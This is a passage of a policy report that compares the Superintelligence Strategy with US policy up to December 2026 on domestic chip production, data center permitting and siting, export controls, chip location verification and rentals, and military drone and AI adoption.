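| Making the dies | Arizona and Taiwan | Already does |
| Making and stacking the memory | South Korea, Taiwan and Japan | Stacking from the second half of 2028, at SK hynix's plant in Indiana |
| Packaging the dies with the memory | Taiwan | Early 2028 at Amkor's plant in Arizona, and before 2029 at TSMC's |
| Assembling servers | Mostly abroad | Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Texas |

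The United States therefore can't make any Blackwells from start to finish. Its share of the dies is harder to determine because TSMC reports revenue by process and product type, not by factory. Arizona could plausibly supply many of them. A standard wafer fits about 60 dies of Blackwell's size, so 10,000 wafers could provide enough for 300,000 processors, before discarding defective dies. But if war cut off Taiwan today, those dies would be useless until someone found another way to package them.

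Nvidia says it will produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. But most of that figure is the value of servers assembled in American factories, including their chips, which still come from Taiwan.

Companies have started to pay for the missing step, packaging. In June 2026 TSMC agreed to buy packaging services in the United States from Amkor for ten years (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month later Nvidia promised Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand its Arizona site (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026). Amkor says customers have already asked for more than the first phase can handle, and it has raised its planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion. The second phase would nearly triple the floor space. Amkor doesn't expect to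 start building it until late 2027, after the tax credit closes to new projects, or to finish it until the end of 2029.

Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of Google's AI chips in 2028. The US government's stake in Intel may matter more for packaging than for making chips. Intel's newest Arizona plant can start processing more than 10,000 wafers a week, but its first products are ordinary computer processors, and Intel doesn't expect the share of working chips to reach the industry norm until early 2027.

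Tom's Hardware expects the first AI chips that never have to leave the United States in about 2028 or 2029, but even those would contain foreign parts. The SK hynix plant will stack and package memory, but the memory silicon will presumably still come from South Korea. The board under the chip will probably come from Japan or Taiwan, where makers of the insulating-film boards used in these chips are concentrated.

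Washington has adopted the Strategy's proposal on chip plants in law and funding, mostly by continuing a policy that began in 2022. The danger that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the plants to remove remains. Building data centers faster adds to it, since each new one needs more chips from Taiwan. It also helps a little, because chips already installed in Texas would keep running through a blockade of Taiwan.

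### The permitting order

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the day the Action Plan was released. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly what 80,000 American homes use, and the power lines, power plants, chip factories and other things they depend on. A project qualifies for the order's benefits if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if officials decide it matters for national security or designate it for another reason.

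Qualifying projects can get financial support, such as loans and tax incentives, and faster environmental review. The order tells agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", which let types of projects that normally do little environmental harm skip the longer reviews. It also tells them to presume that federal money doesn't by itself trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The Action Plan also recommended putting more data centers into FAST-41, a program that gives large projects a public timetable for their permits, and exploring a nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams.

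These measures provide limited help because a data center on private land often needs few federal permits. The company building it mostly has to deal with a county zoning board and a utility, and the President can't overrule either with an executive order.

The federal government has more control over its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. The sites have land, power connections and workers who are used to tight security. That October the Air Force also offered land on five of its bases.

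For deterrence, some of these sites are strange places to put a likely target. Oak Ridge processes uranium for American nuclear weapons, and Savannah River supplies them with tritium. China might want to hit only a data center there, but American commanders would have minutes to decide whether the nuclear arsenal was under attack. The Idaho site is a better choice because it has almost 900 square miles of mostly empty desert.

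### Power and neighbors

Electricity is the tighter limit, because companies can build a data center in a year or two, while a large power plant or transmission line usually takes longer. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., held an auction in December 2025 to secure power for the year starting in mid-2027. The auction fell about 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target, and data centers accounted for most of the expected growth in demand.

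America's AI Action Plan proposes keeping old power plants open, making more use of backup generators, and getting more out of existing transmission lines. It also suggests that large users cut their consumption when the grid is under strain. The Energy Department had already begun using emergency powers to keep plants running, starting with a coal plant in Michigan in May 2025. Delaying closures helps for a few years but adds no new capacity, and several data centers of a thousand megawatts each would soon use up the capacity it preserves.

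Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 was a setback because the state had been one of the easier places to connect a data center. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside federal jurisdiction, so the permitting order offers no way around the pause. The state had already tightened its rules in 2025 with a law that lets the grid operator cut off new users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. The law is close to what the Action Plan recommends and gives households some protection, but a cutoff could interrupt a developer's training run.

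Neighbors object to higher power bills, water use, noise and pollution. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center complex that needed the city's water. In Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, and the NAACP threatened to sue it over the fumes. The officials who decide on zoning know that neighbors vote in local elections, even if the administration calls such projects a matter of national security.

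### Where three of the largest sites are

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centers in remote places, an idea they borrowed from nuclear planning, in which the superpowers put missile silos far from major cities. The permitting order sets thresholds for spending and electric power but not for distance from a city.

xAI's Colossus data centers do worst on this test. They are in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people, and a missile that missed could land in a residential neighborhood.

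OpenAI's first Stargate site is on the edge of Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000 people. Its smaller nearby population is an advantage, but Dyess Air Force Base is on the other side of the city. Dyess has long been a bomber base, and the Air Force plans to station the nuclear-capable B-21 there. An attack on the data center could look like the start of an attack on the bombers, a risk similar to the one at Oak Ridge.

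Meta is building its Hyperion data center among fields in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which has about 20,000 residents. It is the only one of the three that clearly fits the Strategy's advice. Meta seems to have chosen the site for the usual commercial reasons, including a very large plot of land and a utility willing to build gas plants for the data center.

The Strategy's example of an escalation ladder puts attacks on a data center's power plant on the same rungs as attacks on the data center itself. If the plant also serves a city, an attack could also cut power to hospitals and homes. A data center with its own generators is easier to disable without harming anyone else. Companies are buying generators because grid connections are slow, and if they continue, they may advance the Strategy's idea of safe siting more than any federal policy has.

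### Strong doors and open doors

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave large AI data centers exposed than fortify them. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as normal and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still compromise the facilities, and rivals might attack during the long construction. Even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival. They suggest formal understandings not to fortify, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses.

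Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that answers customers' questions. One idea is an AI inspector that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the operator was keeping to agreed limits. Officials could erase the AI afterward so that it wouldn't retain trade secrets, as a human inspector might. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, and getting two hostile governments to trust the same software would be difficult.

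The Action Plan's guidance is nearly the opposite. It calls for new technical standards so that military and intelligence data centers can withstand attacks by the most capable states, and for keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of AI infrastructure altogether. Both proposals are easy to defend, since intelligence agencies need to keep their files secret from China even if access would make it feel safer.

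The two documents conflict less if the secure data centers stay small. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of power, which satellites and utility records can reveal. A rival could therefore tell from the outside that a secure facility using 20 megawatts to sort intelligence reports isn't a bid for a monopoly. At 500 megawatts, a rival couldn't rule out an intelligence recursion. The Action Plan sets no limit on size, so how much the documents conflict depends on what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies build.

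Another recommendation in America's AI Action Plan is harder to reconcile with the Strategy. The plan recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies that would give the military priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. These agreements would be inexpensive and sensible preparation for a war, but they would also give China less reason to spare an ordinary commercial data center in a crisis, since the American military could be using it within hours.

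### How to tell whether capacity is secure

The simplest sign of progress would be a large shipment of AI chips that had never left the country. If a data center chip lasts about five years, a country has to replace about a fifth of its chips each year to keep its computing power from shrinking. If American plants could finish that many chips, the country could maintain its computing power through a long blockade, but not increase it. Companies could make this easy to check by reporting how many finished chips come from American packaging plants. Investment totals are a poor substitute because TSMC can announce $100 billion without saying when it will spend it.

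The plants would also have to keep up without help from Taiwan. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it into volume production. If an invasion cut the Arizona plants off from the engineers who do this work, they could probably keep making their existing chips, but Chinese factories would have years to catch up. Starting a new process in Arizona at the same time as in Taiwan would be good evidence that the knowledge had moved as well as the machines. A plant that could run without Chinese rare earths would also be good evidence, but in October 2026 TSMC was still in early talks with its suppliers about equipment that uses fewer of them.

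Making chips at home would have a drawback for the United States by the Superintelligence Strategy's own reasoning. China could no longer stop a dangerous American AI project by blockading chip supplies, which is one of the slower and less violent methods, and would have to rely more on hacking and missiles. This isn't a good enough reason to stay dependent on Taiwan, but it makes remote data center sites and some form of inspection more important as the chip plants open.

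A federal rule steering the largest data centers away from cities and nuclear facilities would be useful evidence, as would a trial inspection of even one of these data centers. Either would cost little compared with the buildings. It would also help if the power supply could lose a major plant to a missile or a heat wave without blacking out the surrounding region.

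## AI exports to partner countries and the tracking of chips

Many American AI chips go to data centers in partner countries, where Washington has less control over who uses them. The Trump administration has been trying to increase these sales, and since November 2026 it has also been trying to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power from such data centers.

### From country limits to sales packages

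In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that varied by destination, quantity and the security measures the buyer accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Close allies such as Britain and Japan would have faced few limits, while China would have remained cut off. Most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Large American cloud companies could have applied for separate allowances.

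Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that in the meantime companies couldn't be sure which older controls still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated some of them.

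Trump set out his own policy for partner countries in Executive Order 14320, which he signed the day the Action Plan came out. The order directs the government to choose groups of American companies that can supply the whole AI stack and to help them find foreign customers, and it sets no limits by country.

### How Commerce chooses the packages

The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program and recognizes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer of the stack, from chips and data to models, cybersecurity and applications, and its offer is added to a standing list for foreign buyers. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and only needs to supply what that deal requires, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*.

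Commerce took applications for pre-set groups from April to June 2026 and received 78, about three times as many as it expected. On 16 November it named the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Salesforce leads one that combines its cloud service and data tools with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. Applications for the on-demand phase opened on 30 November.

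The program is now called American SI Exports. The administration has started writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't refer to superintelligence in the Strategy's sense.

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a chosen consortium gets help from American diplomats, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Under the order, this financing could include loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The lending agency still has to approve each referred deal, and selection does not guarantee a customer, so Washington's approval of 33 offers does not mean that 33 exports will follow.

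Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the program could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first list doesn't remove this worry, since Microsoft and IBM need little help reaching foreign governments. The on-demand phase could do better, because Commerce can ask what would happen to a particular deal without its help.

The selection process also does little by itself to prevent smuggling, because Commerce evaluates the sellers and smuggling happens after the chips reach the buyers. Export licensing has to provide that protection, and faster reviews could weaken it if BIS has to check more buyers in less time.

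### Chips for the Gulf

The largest deals with partner countries began before the program existed, during Trump's Gulf trip in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there. The known approvals are much smaller:

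| Buyer | Approved | Amount | Rough equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for data centers in the Emirates | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 88,000 |
| Humain, a Saudi state-backed company | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 88,000 |

The last column compares speed at 16-bit arithmetic and counts each GB300 as one processor. G42 and Humain each got permission for much less computing power than Tencent, which BIS cleared to buy 150,000 H200s. But the GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the US government still bars from sale to China, so a diverted GB300 would be worth more to a Chinese developer than any chip it could buy legally.

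The Commerce Department said the G42 and Humain approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it didn't publish the full terms. According to the White House, the UAE also promised to strengthen protections against diversion and to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds in the UAE. The financing benefits American construction but doesn't help prevent chips from being diverted from Abu Dhabi.

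Exports of advanced chips to both countries have required licenses since BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. Under a separate provision for the Emirates, the November 2026 rule requires a license unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). For the preapproved companies, nearly all the protection now depends on how carefully officials vetted them and whether anyone checks them again.

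### What the Strategy would require

The Superintelligence Strategy proposes that governments reliably track where high-end chips are, much as they track uranium. Licensing would cover every recipient and resale, inspections would confirm that the chips are still there, and the chips would report their own location. Governments would also verify that owners have retired their obsolete chips, since a chip written off as scrap could otherwise be used elsewhere.

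The Superintelligence Strategy classifies geolocation as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. It classifies enforcement as a "wicked" problem, one that keeps changing as people adapt to each solution. This distinction seems right, and it is a useful warning against expecting too much from a chip feature.

### Finding a chip by its delay

A chip can't simply report its own coordinates, because its owner could alter the message. Satellite positioning is also a poor fit, since data centers block the signals and a smuggler can fake them. The most practical method measures how long the chip takes to answer:

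1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time that has passed.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

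maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within about 500 kilometers if the signal traveled over fiber, or 750 if it traveled at the full speed of light. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometers away, so the chip isn't in China. An answer from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds over fiber, and the chip's owner could delay it but not speed it up.

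In practice, cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so one server usually narrows the location down to a circle a few hundred kilometers across or larger. Overlapping circles from several servers give a better estimate. This can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't identify a building or even distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, about 25 kilometers away, because that distance changes the delay by only a quarter of a millisecond.

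Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer location checks from Malaysia while the chip was in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, so officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. Location checks can't detect a Chinese company that rents the chip remotely, because the chip is where it should be.

Nvidia has built part of this. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it would offer the software first for Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so it could help honest data center operators notice missing chips, but smugglers are unlikely to install it.

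The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips and make companies report signs of diversion. The Action Plan told officials to explore location verification, but sixteen months later, in November 2026, no federal rule required it. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* described the bills that would mandate chip tracking as still pending in Congress that month.

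Foreign customers may object that a chip able to report its location could also contain an off switch that Washington controls. China's internet regulator raised location tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. An Emirati or Malaysian buyer might have the same worry and, if worried enough, would have a reason to consider Huawei. But a chip can report its location by sending a signed reply to a timing test. This doesn't require an off switch, and outside experts could check that the software does nothing else.

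### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, runs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion worth of them. Megaspeed faces two separate accusations.

One is that it rents the chips to Chinese companies. Global News presents this as fact, while McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls it a suspicion. Even if it is true, whether the rentals broke the law depends on a disputed reading of the rules.

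The other allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China, which would be smuggling. American officials are investigating, but reports in November 2026 still described the company only as suspected of it. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe the chips had been diverted, but Nvidia had sold Megaspeed the chips, so this isn't independent evidence.

America's AI Action Plan proposes exporting full packages of American AI technology, including hardware, models and software, to allies and partners. To keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, it recommends exploring location verification features. Superintelligence Strategy also calls for tracking chips, though it treats this as part of nonproliferation rather than competitiveness. It proposes stricter export licensing to record where chips go, and firmware features that could verify their location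 and disable them if they are moved without authorization.

The Megaspeed case exposed a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Mandatory location checks could have settled much of the smuggling question early. If the checks had placed Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, officials could have moved on to examining the rentals. Officials would have known where to send inspectors if thousands of chips had failed to respond.

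### Subsidiaries and rented chips

BIS has tried to close two other routes to American chips. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore that buys them, or it can rent time on chips that someone else owns.

The October 2023 rule had already required a license for sales to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself was located. The Diffusion Rule moved parts of this control to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some companies wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, BIS said in new guidance that the requirement had applied all along.

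Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The guidance establishes how BIS interprets the law, but doesn't show how many chips went to such firms that year.

Chip rentals were harder to stop, and they were more attractive than smuggling because they appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China.

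The rule on rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's announcement says that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own rule. Its main provisions are:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data center needs a license if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.
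- Separate data centers count as one if they pool their computing power.
- A supplier has to obtain records of the data center's customer checks. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use.
- A data center that already sells this much access to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.
- All advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license unless the recipient is American-owned, in which case the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

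The threshold is about 330 of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, or 750 H200s. At the efficiency assumed for the H200 sales, 750 H200s would take more than 50 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips without a license to serve some customers or adapt an existing model, but it would need a license to train a leading model from scratch. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centers that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). Under that requirement, a data center with 10,000 Blackwell chips could have rented almost 4,900 to Chinese customers, about fifteen times what the new rule allows without a license.

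Under the rule, BIS will consider applications for large rentals case by case rather than ban them. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption is reasonable in principle, but the same chips can train a language model, and BIS would have to find out if a customer switched.

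The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered data centers whose main remote user was Chinese, and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. Companies that relied on the earlier advice will presumably argue that BIS is misstating what the 2023 rule covered.

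Washington now has some of what the Strategy asks for:

| The Strategy's measure | American policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A license naming each recipient | Required for about 45 countries, for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere, and for data centers that rent enough power to Chinese companies |
| Notice of every resale | A resale or change of use may need a license, but there is no general register of who owns each chip |
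| Inspections | Officials can check sites, but the new rule relies mainly on records from data centers and their suppliers |
| Chips that report their location | Optional Nvidia software |

The November rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for the weights of advanced AI models. BIS had never enforced that classification, but it was the only export control written specifically for model weights, and the AI stack that Washington now promotes includes models.

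### Keeping Huawei out or letting chips leak

The administration's case for exports is that a country that can't buy American AI will buy Chinese AI. David Fogel, the Commerce official responsible for global markets, told Congress that "second place failure is not an option", according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. For chips, this argument is hard to reconcile with Huawei's shortage, since a company that can't supply its own country has few chips to export. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project involving only 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

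G42 is probably the best example of a partner leaving Chinese suppliers. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, while Washington was deciding whether to let it have advanced American chips. American technology was the reward, but the threat of refusal also mattered, and a program designed to speed up sales weakens that threat. American chips also don't keep out Chinese software, since a data center full of Nvidia processors can run an open-weight model from Alibaba.

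The argument will get stronger if Huawei's production grows, and selling to partners now would make it harder for them to switch later.

Opponents of these exports argue that every sale abroad creates another place from which chips can be smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. The scale of smuggling is therefore very uncertain, but it doesn't seem to depend simply on how much America exports. Malaysia and Singapore became the main concern when exports to most buyers there needed no license, while exports to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia did. A large campus run by Microsoft is also easier to monitor than dozens of small companies with unfamiliar owners. The evidence supports licensing sales to partners and checking on the chips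 afterward more than it supports selling fewer chips.

An audit would give a better estimate of how many chips are diverted. BIS could choose chips at random from export records and ask to see them. If inspectors found every chip in a sample of 300, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the exported chips were missing, because at a higher rate the sample would very likely have included a missing chip. They would need to spread the sample across many sites, since smugglers tend to take whole servers. Repeating the audit in Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf would show whether licenses affect diversion.

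Commerce could require each on-demand applicant to identify the competing Chinese bid, including how many chips the rival could deliver and when. If most applicants had no such rival, the program would mainly help companies make sales that China couldn't have won. The first useful figures on rentals may come sooner, since data centers with many Chinese customers must apply for licenses by 17 February. BIS could publish how many applied and how much computing power they were renting out, without naming them.

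## Drones, command systems and cyber offense

The Strategy recommends that armed forces adopt AI quickly, with a few safeguards. It notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it much better in the Second. A country could likewise lead in AI research and still lose to a rival that gets the technology to its troops first. Washington has followed the advice on adoption, at least in what it has ordered and paid for. It has done much less on the safeguards, and the strongest ones date from before Trump's second term.

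### How many drones the Pentagon has bought

The Action Plan has little on drones. It recommends that the Commerce Department bring companies and officials together to identify supply chain problems for American drone and robot makers. One reason may be that the administration had already issued separate directives on drones. Executive Order 14307, which Trump signed in June 2025, told the armed forces to buy and train with cheap, capable drones made in America. In a July memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let lower-ranking commanders buy small drones directly, classed them as consumables like ammunition, and set a goal of arming every squad with them by the end of September 2026.

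The main purchases come through the Drone Dominance Program, a series of four contests called Gauntlets. Soldiers fly the competing drones, and the companies that score best get the largest orders. The program mostly buys one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases* gives the original plan from December 2025, and several of its figures had changed by the following summer:

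| | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget over two years | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| First phase | 30,000 drones by July, at $5,000 each | About 2,960 shipped by early June, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 |
| Second phase | More than 30,000 | About 60,000, announced in September |
| Last phase | 150,000, at about $2,300 each | 150,000, at about $3,000 each |
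| Total | 340,000 by January 2028 | More than 200,000 by 2027 |

The lower total may only reflect an earlier cutoff date, since the last contest won't take place until the fall of 2027.

First-phase deliveries were well behind schedule. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported that only one company, the California startup Neros, had shipped its full order. It also reported that only 20,000 drones were on order in June, because one winner had no contract yet. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* quotes Travis Metz, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that helps run the program, as saying that it had ordered 30,000. He may have included the contract that had not yet been issued.

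The drones improved quickly. Only 24% of those in the first contest flew 10 kilometers, while all 11 models tested at long range in the second flew 15, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Officials also described the second group as cheaper, but Neros's prices don't obviously fit that description. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) puts Neros's orders from the contests at roughly $100 million. Its two known orders are for 2,400 and 14,000 drones, or about $6,000 per drone, though the $100 million may include spare parts and control equipment.

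Another 8,000 drones will come from Perennial Autonomy, which Eric Schmidt, who cowrote the Strategy, founded in 2023. The company also has a $500 million contract with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Schmidt therefore had a business interest in military drones when the Strategy called large-scale production a "near-inevitable step". That interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and the war in Ukraine provides enough to support the judgment.

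The program is a small part of the Pentagon's spending on unmanned systems, which exceeded $6 billion over the past year. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered over 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East. More than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones and about 1,300 were attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

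### Chinese parts in American drones

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that Beijing could withhold drone parts at a decisive moment. China already withheld parts on a small scale in October 2024, when it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, and the company had to ration batteries to its customers.

A law Congress passed in 2019 bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, but it doesn't cover motors or batteries. Starting in October 2027, another law will bar the Pentagon from buying batteries from six Chinese companies. Motors may be the harder problem, because most of them need rare-earth magnets and China makes nearly all of the world's supply.

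The administration has also tried to shrink the civilian market for foreign drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before it can be sold in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their key parts. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can still sell models approved earlier. The commission soon exempted drones the Pentagon had vetted and those with mostly American parts. The rule should give American factories more customers, but it applies to allies as well as to China, so it is broader than the Strategy's concern requires. The Pentagon's own program is more open to allies. Skycutter, a London company with a Ukrainian design, won the program's first contest.

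It is unclear how much dependence on China remains. Harper quotes a social media post in which officials said the second contest's drones came from a supply chain "more closely tied to the American industrial base". In June, Metz spoke of moving supply chains to the United States "as we progress". Both statements imply that the work is unfinished, but neither gives a number. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the share of motors, batteries and magnets that come from China in each phase. Until then, "partly adopted" is the right grade for this part of the Strategy.

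### Hotlines and exchanges

The Strategy's drone proposal also includes crisis hotlines and routine exchanges meant to prevent accidental clashes. The June order, Hegseth's July memo and the Drone Dominance Program contain neither.

Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed in November 2025 to set up military channels for defusing incidents, and the two governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Officials could use either of these general channels to discuss a drone, but they help most when both sides have agreed beforehand what to say. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to answer a radio call, and the other side would want to know whether anyone was controlling it, whether its operator could call it back, and whether others were on their way.

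The Pentagon plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027, according to Yeni Safak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces*. Nothing announced so far makes the command responsible for exchanges on drones with China, though it would be a natural office to handle them. Drone hotlines and exchanges therefore count as "not addressed".

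### AI from planning to attack

Modern forces collect far more data than their staff can read, and the Strategy accepts that AI will sort it for commanders. The Action Plan treats this mainly as an administrative problem. It recommends that the Pentagon list the workflows to automate first, then permanently switch each one to AI as soon as practicable after AI has done it successfully. It also calls for a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems, and for priority access to commercial computing power in an emergency.

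A permanent switch to automation is sensible for travel claims but riskier for the work of a wartime headquarters, because officers who stop doing a task gradually lose the ability to notice when the machine does it badly.

The January 2026 strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, goes much further. In it, Hegseth orders an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects. Agent Network would build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Swarm Forge would test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry would improve simulations, which could serve much the same purpose as the proving ground. Another project would give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models.

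Hegseth also wants the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding adjusted. In his unclassified memo, he asks officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not to count its mistakes.

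The Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon keep refining its guidance on responsible AI. Hegseth addresses responsible AI, but under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". His main instructions there are to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose developers restrict lawful military uses.

### Who has to approve an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a human "in the loop" could just click "accept, accept, accept" because events move too fast to do anything else. They would require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, to keep a small machine error from turning into a "flash war". The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices sharply down and back up in about half an hour.

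The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the Biden administration updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. Senior officials must review any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself before the Pentagon develops it, and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

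Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator don't normally need the senior reviews. Neros's Archer appears to fall into this group, since its operator picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch by itself only if jamming cuts the radio link. Skycutter avoided jamming by trailing up to 20 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, which keeps a person in control until impact but limits the drone's range. For drones this small, the Strategy would probably accept either design.

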